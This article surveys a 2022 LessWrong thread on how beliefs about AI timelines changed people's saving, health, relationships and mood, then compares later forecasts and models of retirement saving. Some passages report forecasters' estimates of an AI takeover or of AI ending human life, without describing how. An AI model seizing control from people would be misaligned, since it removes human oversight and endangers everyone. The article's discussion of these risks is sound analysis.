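# The 2022 LessWrong thread "How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?"

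## The question of July 2022 and the timelines behind the answers

*How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* is a thread on the web forum LessWrong. The user Quadratic Reciprocity opened it on 11 July 2022 by asking whether readers' beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive had affected anything in their personal lives, such as saving, relationships or health. The post received 80 points and 50 comments. LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, hosts essays on reasoning, decision-making and AI. Many of its users have worried for years that advanced AI could end human life.

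Quadratic Reciprocity asked about self-interested decisions and set aside the choice to work on AI safety for altruistic reasons. The example was a person who expects transformative AI in 20 years and should presumably live a bit differently from people who don't expect to see it in their lifetimes. Several respondents wrote about their altruistic plans anyway.

An AI timeline is a person's belief about when AI will reach a given level. It is best stated as probabilities over years, since a single date doesn't show how sure the person is. A median timeline is the year by which the person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can. Transformative AI, the term in the question, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecaster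 Ajeya Cotra used the same comparison in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and added that such a system need not be full AGI. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend.

P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People often confuse it with a timeline. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats the two separately. He thinks AGI is as likely as not by 2034, and he puts P(doom) at 20%. A thirty-year international pause would delay AGI by decades, but he thinks it would have a much smaller effect on P(doom), because a late catastrophe still counts. The two beliefs are still related, because he also thinks alignment work has a better chance if AGI arrives later.

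Pessimism about P(doom) had been spreading on LessWrong for some months before the thread. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote there that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should aim to help it "die with slightly more dignity", meaning raise its odds of survival even while they stayed close to zero. The timelines in circulation were less extreme. In June Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, guessed that there was about a 15% chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, which put his median after 2040. By "singularity" he meant something like a world economy that doubles every year or two. At the start of August, three weeks after the thread, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She also gave rough probabilities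 of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

### The dates people gave

Most respondents gave no date. They wrote that time was short, or that "we're all dead soon", and described what they were doing about it. The table lists the main timelines, in years from July 2022, that people in the thread gave for the arrival of AI or its consequences. It leaves out the 2040s and 50s, which a doctor in India had expected when entering medical school but no longer did, and Christiano's estimate of 40% by 2040, which another commenter quoted.

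| Who wrote it, and what | In calendar years | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retired IT manager, nearly seventy: AGI "in just a few years" | roughly 2025 to 2027 | Late if "a few" meant three or four |
| Programmer: timelines down to "5-10 years" | mid-2027 to mid-2032 | Window not yet open |
| One-line comment: "It might be 6 years" | mid-2028 | Still running |
| Developer of cryptocurrency apps: a "decent chance" of being dead in ten years | by mid-2032 | Still running |
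| Doctor in India, citing the forecasting site Metaculus on human-level AGI | 2035 | Still running |
| Hypothetical case: 10 to 200 years, with a peak at 20 | 2032 to 2222, peak 2042 | Still running |

This is a thin record of people's timelines, and the table makes it look fuller than it is. A commenter made up the range in the last row to argue that someone that unsure shouldn't do anything strange yet, so it isn't anyone's forecast. The doctor was repeating a website's figure from memory. The developer's ten years mix a timeline with P(doom), because someone could expect AGI by 2030 and still expect to be alive in 2032. Forecasts worded with "might" or "decent chance" also can't be proved wrong, so the person who wrote "It might be 6 years" will have made no error if nothing has happened by July 2028.

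One respondent did give a number, about 94% odds of "an okay outcome", which is close to a P(doom) of 6%. This doesn't imply a timeline, since a person could give the same odds while expecting AGI in 2025 or in 2090. The same respondent discussed short timelines without saying whether they were likely.

Only the retired manager's forecast has arguably passed its date. AGI in the sense above had not arrived by December 2026, and even the forecasters with the shortest timelines still place it in the future. The forecast was therefore too early if "just a few years" meant three or four, but if it meant five, seven months remain.

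Most people who gave their own dates, such as six years or five to ten, expected AI well before Cotra's 2040 or Christiano's even later median. Few commenters gave long timelines. When one asked who still argued for broad ones, another replied that most sceptics "aren't arguing at all, they're just getting on with their lives". That seems right to me, and it means that the dates come from people already worried enough to reply.

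### Forecasts four years later

By the end of 2026, several of the specialists had moved past the programmer's and the one-line commenter's dates. Alexander's figures are the most conservative of the group. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no pause and no catastrophe such as nuclear war.

Part of the reason for the shift is measurement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of models, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months. An updated plot from November 2026 adds much longer tasks and shows some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable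 Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who produced the update for METR, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A second METR publication moved forecasts more. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal evidence at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was now doing research on AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works out what such a doubling requires. Computing power is one input to progress, and its growth did not double in pace, so better algorithms have to arrive two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Finding algorithms takes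 both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, and perhaps ten times once the easy discoveries are gone. If the acceleration feeds on itself, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year. Cotra's median four years earlier had been 2040, though a conditional extrapolation is a weaker claim than a median forecast.

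Christiano's estimates moved as far. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if developers do not slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. In 2022 he had given a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030, or about 2% a year over seven and a half years. The comparison is loose because "singularity" and "superintelligence" are different milestones, but that difference can't explain a rise from 2% to 33%. A week before the interview, in the lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he had spoken of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he changed his mind partly because AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical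 results in about a month.

These numbers are uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate, and METR's staff thought much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Time horizons are also measured on tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

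Forecasters outside this circle also expect a longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), reports that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median of 2050 in a Forecasting Research Institute survey. The survey ran in April and May 2026, before METR's assessment, and used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. Different definitions surely explain some of the gap between 2034 and 2050, but I doubt they explain all of it.

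### Whether the date keeps receding

A common complaint about short timelines is that AGI is always said to be about to arrive. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from mid-2025, compares this talk to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. It suggests that some of the alarm may be private distress that people have attached to a real problem. It proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom.

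The first commenter to reply objected to the date. The commenter wrote that most people with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they already expected a quiet 2028 and would learn little from one.

Forecasters should also move their dates somewhat later if time passes without transformative AI and they learn nothing else. Cotra's 2022 figures give roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI by about 2026. If she had since learned only that it hadn't come, her new median would be the date when her original curve reaches 55%, halfway through the remaining 90%. That date is about 2045 if the probability rises evenly between 2040 and 2050, so her median would be five years later without any mistake on her part.

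Forecasters' predicted dates seem to have been getting closer rather than steadily receding. Cotra's median moved ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022. The doctor in the thread had once expected AGI to become a concern in the 2040s and 50s, and the programmer's timeline had also been getting shorter.

The best case for the complaint comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and somewhat later once growth in computing power slows.

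The forecast dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines shortened slightly in August. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They all expected AI that outclasses the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

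So the claim that the expected date only recedes is false. A subtler complaint is that forecasts keep getting nearer because the community's alarm always rises, and no list of revised medians can rule that out. Measurements of what AI does are better evidence, and by those measurements the end of 2026 does not feel basically like mid-2025, even if Naam is right that the benchmarks overstate the models' abilities.

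The thread also has a few dates that nobody can revise, which are better still. The programmer's window runs from July 2027 to July 2032. The six years given in the one-line comment end in July 2028, half a year after the proposed time to reconsider.

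## What respondents said they changed, and how strong the evidence is

At least 16 people in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* described their own lives in enough detail to categorize. Eight had already acted on their timelines, not counting changes of mood. The table shows the number of people in each area of life, by how far the change had progressed.

| Area of life | Done or under way | Planned | Only considered | Deliberately unchanged |
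|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving and spending | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Health and personal risk | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryonics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Work and study | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Relationships | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Children | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mood | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The counts cover what people wrote about themselves and leave out general advice. Each person counts once per cell but can appear in several cells, and one respondent accounts for eight of the 40 entries. People who worried less about something but didn't act on it are counted under "only considered". Four pairs of neighbouring passages could each come from one person or two. Counting two people for each pair would raise the number of respondents to 20 and add one to the mood row. Another reader would surely sort a few entries differently. For instance, the doctor's plan to leave India is listed under personal risk but has as much to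 do with money.

### Health and everyday risks

The talkative respondent had a job they liked and a plan to retire early. They had gone back and forth about being a "health nut" and now felt confident that it wasn't worth it. They had also tried caring less about unhealthy food, but found that too much of it immediately made them feel worse, physically and mentally. A short timeline makes long-term health effects matter less, but not immediate ones like these.

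The same person later wrote that they had been to the dentist. Grinding their teeth had begun to cause damage and seemed likely to lead to jaw trouble and worn enamel. A mouth guard would help, but they found guards uncomfortable, and short timelines "probably" changed their decision from getting one to not getting one. Another commenter then described a type worn nightly for a week and then only once every week or two. The respondent said they would look into it, and the thread doesn't include a final decision.

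The timeline could tip a close decision about wearing the guard, but not a clear one. If transformative AI would make tooth damage irrelevant, either by killing everyone or by making teeth easy to repair, then damage matters only if it comes before the AI does. On Cotra's 2022 figures, there was a 65% chance that transformative AI would not have arrived by 2036, so damage expected in that year still counts about two-thirds as much. Wearing the guard once a week instead of every night makes a bigger difference, because it cuts the discomfort by six-sevenths. Someone who expected AGI within five years would discount the damage much more.

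This respondent had also stopped worrying about dying of Covid or in a car, because the very high expected value they once gave their life had come down. This reasoning depends more on P(doom) than on the timeline. If AGI is five years away and will probably go well, someone who dies in a crash this year could miss out on an extremely long and good life, which is a reason to drive more carefully. The respondent thought this change was probably specific to them, and added that milder variants might have ended the worry about Covid anyway.

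### Whether cryonics matters less or more

Cryonics means freezing people after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Nobody in the thread had signed up or cancelled because of AI. One person, who expected everyone to die soon, saw no point in cryonics. A physicist who was moving into alignment worried somewhat less about signing up their parents, who were in their late fifties. Another commenter wrote that there was a decent argument that cryonics mattered more now, but didn't give it when asked.

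In a 2025 LessWrong exchange in *Martin Randall's Shortform*, Randall argued that short timelines and high risk make cryonics less attractive, and had expected more people to change their minds publicly. A commenter tested this with a cost-benefit script whose key input was the year in which medicine begins to extend lives faster than people age. If that year is 2030, signing up is never worthwhile, even when the chance of an existential catastrophe before 2035 is raised to 40%. If it is 2040, a 30-year-old should wait until at least 41 to sign up, and gains less than $10,000. If it is 2050, signing up now is worthwhile, but waiting 13 years is better and yields about $45,000.

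The opposing argument is that early AGI would help people who die soon by shortening the time their frozen bodies must be kept cold before revival is possible. One of the main dangers during that wait is that society doesn't stay stable for long enough. The script leaves this out because it assumes a 5% chance of revival whatever the date.

Both sides can be right, because the value of a cryonics contract depends on the chance of dying before ageing is curable multiplied by the chance of being revived. A short timeline lowers the chance of dying first. It also raises the chance of revival if AI goes well, but a catastrophe would eliminate that chance. For a healthy person in their twenties, the low chance of dying first should be the deciding factor. For someone terminally ill, only the chance of revival matters, so P(doom) is more important than when advanced AI arrives.

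### Relationships and the use of time

One respondent wrote "I asked out my crushes" and reported only that it had worked out well. The cryptocurrency developer called the prospect of an early death "very motivational". This person and a partner of about ten years broke up in 2021 and got back together in 2022.

Another respondent described themselves as extremely reclusive and afraid of intimacy. Troubled by the thought of not reaching forty, they were considering leaving their parents' house to have some real-life experiences before the world changed too much, but said they had not done so. When a commenter later reminded them that time had passed, they replied that they had made a small start in the past month or so by staying on a friend's organic farm. They said they felt physically and emotionally healthier but had less time to think.

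A short timeline seems to encourage these changes by setting a deadline, since it takes away the option of asking next year. But it also leaves a couple less time to benefit from an awkward conversation. In *Til death or the Singularity*, Cotra openly accepts having less time. She expects a marriage that begins now to last about ten years, because AI may kill the couple or give them choices, such as uploading their minds, that marriage vows were never meant to cover. She thinks such a marriage can still be very meaningful. A reader replied that more thoughtful people should write about how short timelines had concretely changed their decisions, so such accounts were apparently still scarce.

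Respondents also changed how they spent their spare time. The person with the dental problem had been learning two programming languages, Haskell and Clojure, for fun and for the long run, but now felt they had no time for it. They weren't sure whether that was a good thing. The programmer with a 5–10 year timeline had started writing short stories because they thought human writers would soon be obsolete and this was the last chance to write something people might want to read. The doctor made the same forecast but drew the opposite conclusion, that starting a novel would be a waste of time. The difference may be partly because a novel takes much longer to write than a short story.

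### Mood, here and on a neighbouring forum

Six people said their AI timelines affected their mood, and four of them felt better. The recluse and the respondent with the dental problem felt worse; the latter had already been anxious about AI and was now "maybe 30% more anxious". One person wrote that the effect "did wonders" for their mental health. They found it more satisfying for everyone to die together "with a bang" than by slow decay, and suspected that this need for drama was part of the appeal of doomsday cults. Another found it relaxing not to care about long-term politics.

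Answers to a similar question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, were much darker. At least six people described distress. One had sought counselling and found that antidepressants helped, and another had months of worse insomnia. Some had recovered, and at least one person reported hardly any emotional effect. The wording probably explains part of the contrast, because the forum's question asked directly about terror, excitement and ways of coping, which gave people who were suffering more reason to answer.

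### What would show that a timeline was the cause

The thread lacks the information needed to show that AI timelines changed anyone's behaviour. It has no information on how respondents lived before their timelines changed, or on how similar people with unchanged timelines lived.

Eight out of 16 is also not an estimate of the share of LessWrong users who changed something, because people whose lives had gone on as before had less to write about. A few unaffected people did answer, such as one who owned an index fund and otherwise tried not to think about AI. In two later threads, the answers leaned towards no change. CyrilB (2025), in *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, asked Effective Altruism Forum users whether they were living as if AI might soon kill them and everyone they loved. Of the three people who answered, one tried to make altruistic decisions with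 AGI in mind but otherwise lived day by day. Another, a university teacher, said he would carry on as always. The third thought "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years. Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, got two replies, neither from anyone who had stopped.

Nearly everything in the thread is self-report, and some of it would be hard to check even in principle. A 30% rise in anxiety, for example, has no clear baseline. Other claims are easier to check. A payslip could confirm that one respondent cut contributions to a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account.

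The lack of a baseline matters most for the restored relationship. Couples who have been together for ten years sometimes separate and reunite, and the developer didn't say what their own AI timeline was when the couple broke up. If the developer's timeline was already short in 2021, it can hardly explain why the couple separated that year and reunited the next.

Several respondents named causes other than AI timelines, which makes their accounts more believable but leaves timelines a smaller role. One who had become more motivated and less preoccupied with small things wrote that AI was probably not the main reason and that "age & wisdom surely count too". The programmer gave up on early retirement partly because they had learned from time off during the pandemic that not working didn't suit them. The respondent with the dental problem was planning a trip to Thailand that they had always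 wanted to take, and thought short timelines had influenced this "somewhat, but not too significantly". The recluse had feared dying young for as long as they could remember, long before they associated the fear with AI or a particular date.

Five of the entries in the table are plans, and people often don't carry out their plans. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong, cites a finding by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so. At that rate, two or three of the five plans would fail. One is still open, because the doctor hoped to be a citizen of another country within seven years, or by mid-2029. In *From Intention to Enactment*, which surveyed Chinese undergraduates three times, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly did not report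 doing so later. Researchers also sometimes treat intentions as actions. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) criticised a study of nearly 8,000 people that claimed to motivate action on climate change but had measured only intentions.

### Experiments on timelines and on sincerity

Assigning timelines at random avoids most of these problems. The political scientists Anil Menon and BaoBao Zhang did this with 2,440 US adults, according to UC Merced (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant date. Random assignment controls for self-selection and other causes. But people can read "2026"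 in a short text without believing it, and the survey asked about jobs and policy rather than health or relationships. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who revised their own timelines after years of reading about AI.

Another way to test whether people mean what they say is to make the belief cost them money. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) did this with followers of Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California who had announced that the world's final catastrophe would begin on 21 May 2011. Followers believed that money would be useless after that date. The design would work equally well if the belief were secular or true.

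In the two weeks before the date, the researchers recruited people outside Camping's Bible study and, for comparison, outside a Seventh-day Adventist church. Adventists also expect a Judgment Day but reject attempts to date it. Each participant saw amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 immediately. The smallest circled amount was their cutoff. Coin tosses decided whether the choice would count, with a probability of either 50% or 6%. If it counted, the researchers drew one of the amounts at random. They paid that amount by post-dated cheque if it was at or above the cutoff, and otherwise paid $5 immediately. The cutoff didn't affect which amount was drawn, so participants had nothing to gain by misstating it.

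The final sample had 23 Camping followers and 29 Adventists. The Adventists' median cutoff was $7. All but one of the followers preferred $5 now to any amount up to $500, and the exception held out for $200. The researchers turned these answers into beliefs with a simple equation. If v is the cutoff, p the chance that the world carries on, and δ the ordinary discount for waiting four weeks, a person is indifferent when

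5 = δ × p × v.

The Adventists' median gives δ = 5/7, or about 0.71, if they were sure that the world would continue. Putting v = 500 into the equation for the followers gives p = 1.4%, so they gave the prophecy at least a 98.6% chance of being true. That fits the certainty most of them expressed in the questionnaire. Changing the odds that the choice would count made no significant difference.

The sample was tiny, and about half of those approached dropped out after reading the consent form. Some refused because the task looked like gambling or work on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may be missing from the sample. Ethics rules kept the researchers from offering much more than $500. Even so, a choice between $5 and a chance of $500 is a far better test of sincerity than anything in the LessWrong thread.

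The same method would be hard to apply to AI timelines. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that money will be worthless by the payment date should ask for twice as much as other people, or $14 where the median Adventist asked for $7. The Adventists' answers varied so much that their mean was about $20, and a few dozen participants would be too few to detect a doubling. A delay of several years would also make ordinary impatience harder to separate from beliefs about AI, and some respondents thought money might still matter after AGI. The closest choice in the thread is the cut to the 401(k), which gave up a tax advantage to have money sooner, but a young worker saving for a house might do the same.

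## Does a short timeline make saving pointless?

The most concrete financial change in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* came from the respondent who cut their 401(k) contributions because they couldn't touch that money for almost four decades. They put more into near-term investments instead, so they may have been saving as much as before. The programmer with the 5–10 year timeline made a bigger change. They had once accepted a much worse quality of life to save as much as possible for early retirement, but now spent more of their money.

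Other respondents kept saving. The one with the dental problem had considered giving up their plan to build a nest egg and retire early, but expected this to make them anxious. That is a good reason to keep saving whatever the date of AGI, because they get the peace of mind now. Another held a broad index fund as a hedge against a future in which alignment is solved, there is little or no universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), shares still pay returns, and money is still useful to them. They thought this combination unlikely. One commenter half-jokingly recommended taking out a mortgage or other loan to "borrow from the post-singularity future".

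### The argument for saving less

Nobody in the thread set the argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. AGI will arrive before the saver retires.
2. If it goes badly, the saver will be dead.
3. If it goes well, everyone will have so much that savings hardly matter.
4. So money saved for retirement is wasted.

Forecasts of AGI are too uncertain for savers to assume it will arrive before they retire. The commenter who made up the forecast of 10 to 200 years advised waiting for strong signs that AGI is five to ten years away before switching from long-term growth to getting the most out of one's money soon. When asked what those signs would be, the commenter had no great indicators to offer, but noted that machines were still far from human performance in complex work such as cooking and warehousing. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the signs come years in advance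 and savers can access their money when they see them. Some forecasters would say that the signs had arrived by late 2026.

People could survive some bad AGI outcomes, contrary to the claim that savers will be dead if AGI goes badly. The doctor in India expected AGI either to fix everything or to kill everyone, and thought savings would be irrelevant in both cases. They were saving as a hedge against a slower transition with a long period of mass unemployment, which they considered less likely than not, because savings would matter most then. They worried about unemployment because they expected automation to destroy the value of India's cheap labour and doubted that the country could afford a basic income. Another respondent thought that humanity might survive on a relatively tiny allowance while AI took everything else.

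The doctor mostly accepted that money won't matter if AGI goes well. They thought that even if a small group controlled the AGI, only someone close to being a billionaire could buy better treatment than everyone else. Another commenter questioned whether investments would keep their value, since AI that can copy itself might disrupt capital markets as well as labour markets. If so, people could still need money after AGI and find that their shares were worthless.

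Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would apply only to money that someone plans to spend after AGI. It gives no reason to go without emergency savings for a job loss next year.

### What $10,000 of retirement savings is worth

A simple model shows how much each premise matters. Suppose someone saves $10,000 for 35 years and it grows by 5% a year after inflation, to about $55,200. Let m be their median timeline in years, and suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it comes. The chance that it still hasn't come by year T is then

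S = 0.5^(T/m).

Let k be the chance that, if AGI has come, the saver is alive and the money still counts. The expected useful sum is

$55,200 × (S + (1 − S) × k).

| Median timeline (m) | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $400 | $5,900 | $27,800 |
| 10 years | $4,900 | $9,900 | $30,000 |
| 20 years | $16,400 | $20,300 | $35,800 |

With a ten-year median and no chance that money counts after AGI, the expected sum is less than half of the original $10,000, so the case for spending it now looks strong. But a 10% chance that money still counts (k = 0.1) raises the expected sum to nearly $10,000, and a 50% chance raises it to about $30,000. At k = 0.5 the date of AGI makes little difference, because the expected sum with a five-year median is more than three-quarters of the sum with a 20-year median. People who disagree about whether to save tend to argue about timelines,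 but k matters at least as much. P(doom) sets an upper limit on k, so someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI kills everyone can't have a k above 0.8.

People who are sure that k is zero can use a rule of thumb. Money that grows by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years. If the median timeline is shorter than that, the chance that the money will be useful halves faster than the money doubles, so waiting lowers its expected value no matter when they retire.

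The model values every dollar equally, although an extra dollar is worth far more to someone who has lost their job than to someone whom AGI has made rich. It also fixes the return at 5%, although an AI boom could raise share prices and a crash could wipe them out. Finally, its constant yearly chance of AGI makes long delays less likely than some forecasters think. Scott Alexander's forecast has a median of 2034 and reaches 75% in 2045. A constant chance starting in late 2026 with the same median would reach 75% about three years earlier.

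Money can also affect a person's share of the new economy. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled households that expect AI to take over all human labour. When wealth had no effect on who controlled the AI workers, households saved less and ran down their capital for the first 5–12 years. When each household's share of AI labour was proportional to its wealth, they began by saving about 80% of output. Maresca calls such rates extreme and doesn't expect them in practice. The households also gain no advantage over each other, because they all save more and their shares stay the same. Still, the same short timeline can justify saving less or much more, depending on what money buys afterwards.

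### Getting the money out early

The model also assumes that the saver has to wait 35 years, which isn't true of a 401(k). In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told people who fear an AI catastrophe to keep saving most of what they otherwise would. He pointed out that an American can empty a retirement account in about a week by paying a 10% penalty and income tax, and thought the tax advantages would outweigh the penalty before many years had passed.

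That is optimistic for someone with a steady income. Suppose a worker pays 22% income tax both now and at withdrawal, earns 7% a year, and would pay 15% tax on each year's gains in an ordinary account. After the penalty, the 401(k) takes about 14 years to come out ahead. Someone who expects to need the money within ten years therefore has a reasonable case for moving it, as the respondent in the thread did. Employer matching can reverse that result. So can unemployment, because if the worker loses their job and their tax rate drops to 12%, the lower rate cancels the penalty straight away. The retirement account therefore does well in mass unemployment, which the doctor was saving for.

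Mowshowitz also gave reasons to save that don't depend on the tax rules. He thought that wealth gives people some influence over what happens, and that cash would be very valuable in some extreme futures. He also thought that people who aren't prepared for a normal future will find that stressful, and that spending as if there were no future stops being fun well before the end of even the shortest timelines.

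### Why not borrow?

If money won't matter after AGI, debt won't either, so the argument for saving less seems to be an argument for borrowing. The commenter who suggested borrowing imagined a friendly superintelligence creating so much abundance that debts somehow disappear.

Borrowing money in the hope that AGI will cancel the debt gains little, even on a short timeline. Suppose someone with a median AGI timeline of ten years borrows $10,000 at 7% and owes it all back, with interest, in ten years. On that timeline, there is a 50% chance that AGI hasn't come by then, in which case they owe about $19,700. The expected repayment is about $9,800, so they gain less than $200 on average, even if AGI is certain to cancel the debt. At a higher interest rate, they lose money on average. They also have to repay the loan in the cases where life has gone on as normal and they have nothing to show for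 it.

Mowshowitz advised against taking on debt, except for mortgages. A borrower who plans to repay a loan in 2033 if the world still exists has to prepare for that now, so the loan gives them little extra to spend. Borrowing without planning to repay requires great confidence about the timing and a very good use for the money. Yudkowsky's position at the time was that AGI seemed inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapsed, and that it would almost certainly kill everyone. Even on that view, Mowshowitz argued, there was a large chance that the borrower would be alive when the debt came due. Mortgages are different because they have low interest rates and good tax treatment, though owning a house also ties up money and makes it harder to move.

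Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly end human life. Critics ask why they don't take out giant thirty-year loans. In *What does it do to your daily life*, they reply that no bank would lend to people who plan to spend the money on warnings or luxuries and expect to be dead before repayment, and that they won't lie to get a loan. This is a good answer about giant loans but a weaker one about ordinary mortgages, because a bank that has a salary and a house as security doesn't need to ask when the borrower expects the world to end.

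### What worried people did later

Evidence about whether people who work on AI risk save less is mostly anecdotal. *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) takes its title from a remark at a party in London in the summer of 2022, around the time of the thread. An alignment researcher told Tobes that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. For weeks afterwards, Tobes wondered about paying less into a pension, and a year later was still wondering whether the contributions were a waste of money. The remark is second-hand and concerns one unnamed organisation, and Tobes warns that the stories come from a "so so" memory.

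Soares is a firmer case. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, an October article in Fortune (Gioino, 2026), reports that he told a podcast this himself. He also put the chance that humanity doesn't have another ten years at more than 50%. But the 401(k) dates from his job at Google, which he left in 2014, and people can't keep paying into a former employer's plan. Soares and Yudkowsky also write that they would be "financially fine" if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age, so they don't consider their 401(k)s very informative. They are right, because someone who can already afford to retire gives up little by not saving more. Most people in their twenties can't afford to retire.

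Advice on LessWrong has tended to favour saving. When the user Yanni asked who had made noteworthy life changes because of AGI, someone who had moved across the Pacific in 2021 to join Anthropic recommended saving for retirement anyway. They reasoned that it "is not actually that expensive", while a person who is wrong only about the timing could have a remarkably bad time. Annapurna got similar replies in November 2026, even though timelines had become much shorter. One commenter argued that if AI might create a permanent underclass, people have a reason to stay out of it, and spending their savings won't help. The other, who was trying to be more careful with money, wrote that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them.

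Both Mowshowitz and the Anthropic employee mention RAND, the American think tank that worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Its staff supposedly didn't save for retirement because they didn't expect to live long enough. Mowshowitz calls this famous, while the employee says only that they believe it happened. Neither gives a source, so the story shouldn't count as evidence.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

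Economists have studied whether people save less when they fear nuclear war. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1982) compared private saving in the United States over time with the Doomsday Clock, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe. People saved much less when the threat was greater, though Slemrod didn't consider the tests conclusive. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod 1990) compared nineteen rich countries in 1981–84. After adjusting for other influences on saving, Slemrod found that a 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

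*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) found the same pattern among individual Americans, using telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were more likely to be drawing down their savings instead of adding to them, and they planned to save less. This remained true after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

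It is reassuring that three different kinds of data agree, but all three are correlations. Nineteen countries is a small sample, and a time series can't separate fear of war from everything else that changed in the same years. The studies support the claim that people save less when they fear they won't live to spend the money. But nuclear war offers no chance of everyone becoming rich, so the studies can't show how people respond to AI that might also make them wealthy or unemployed.

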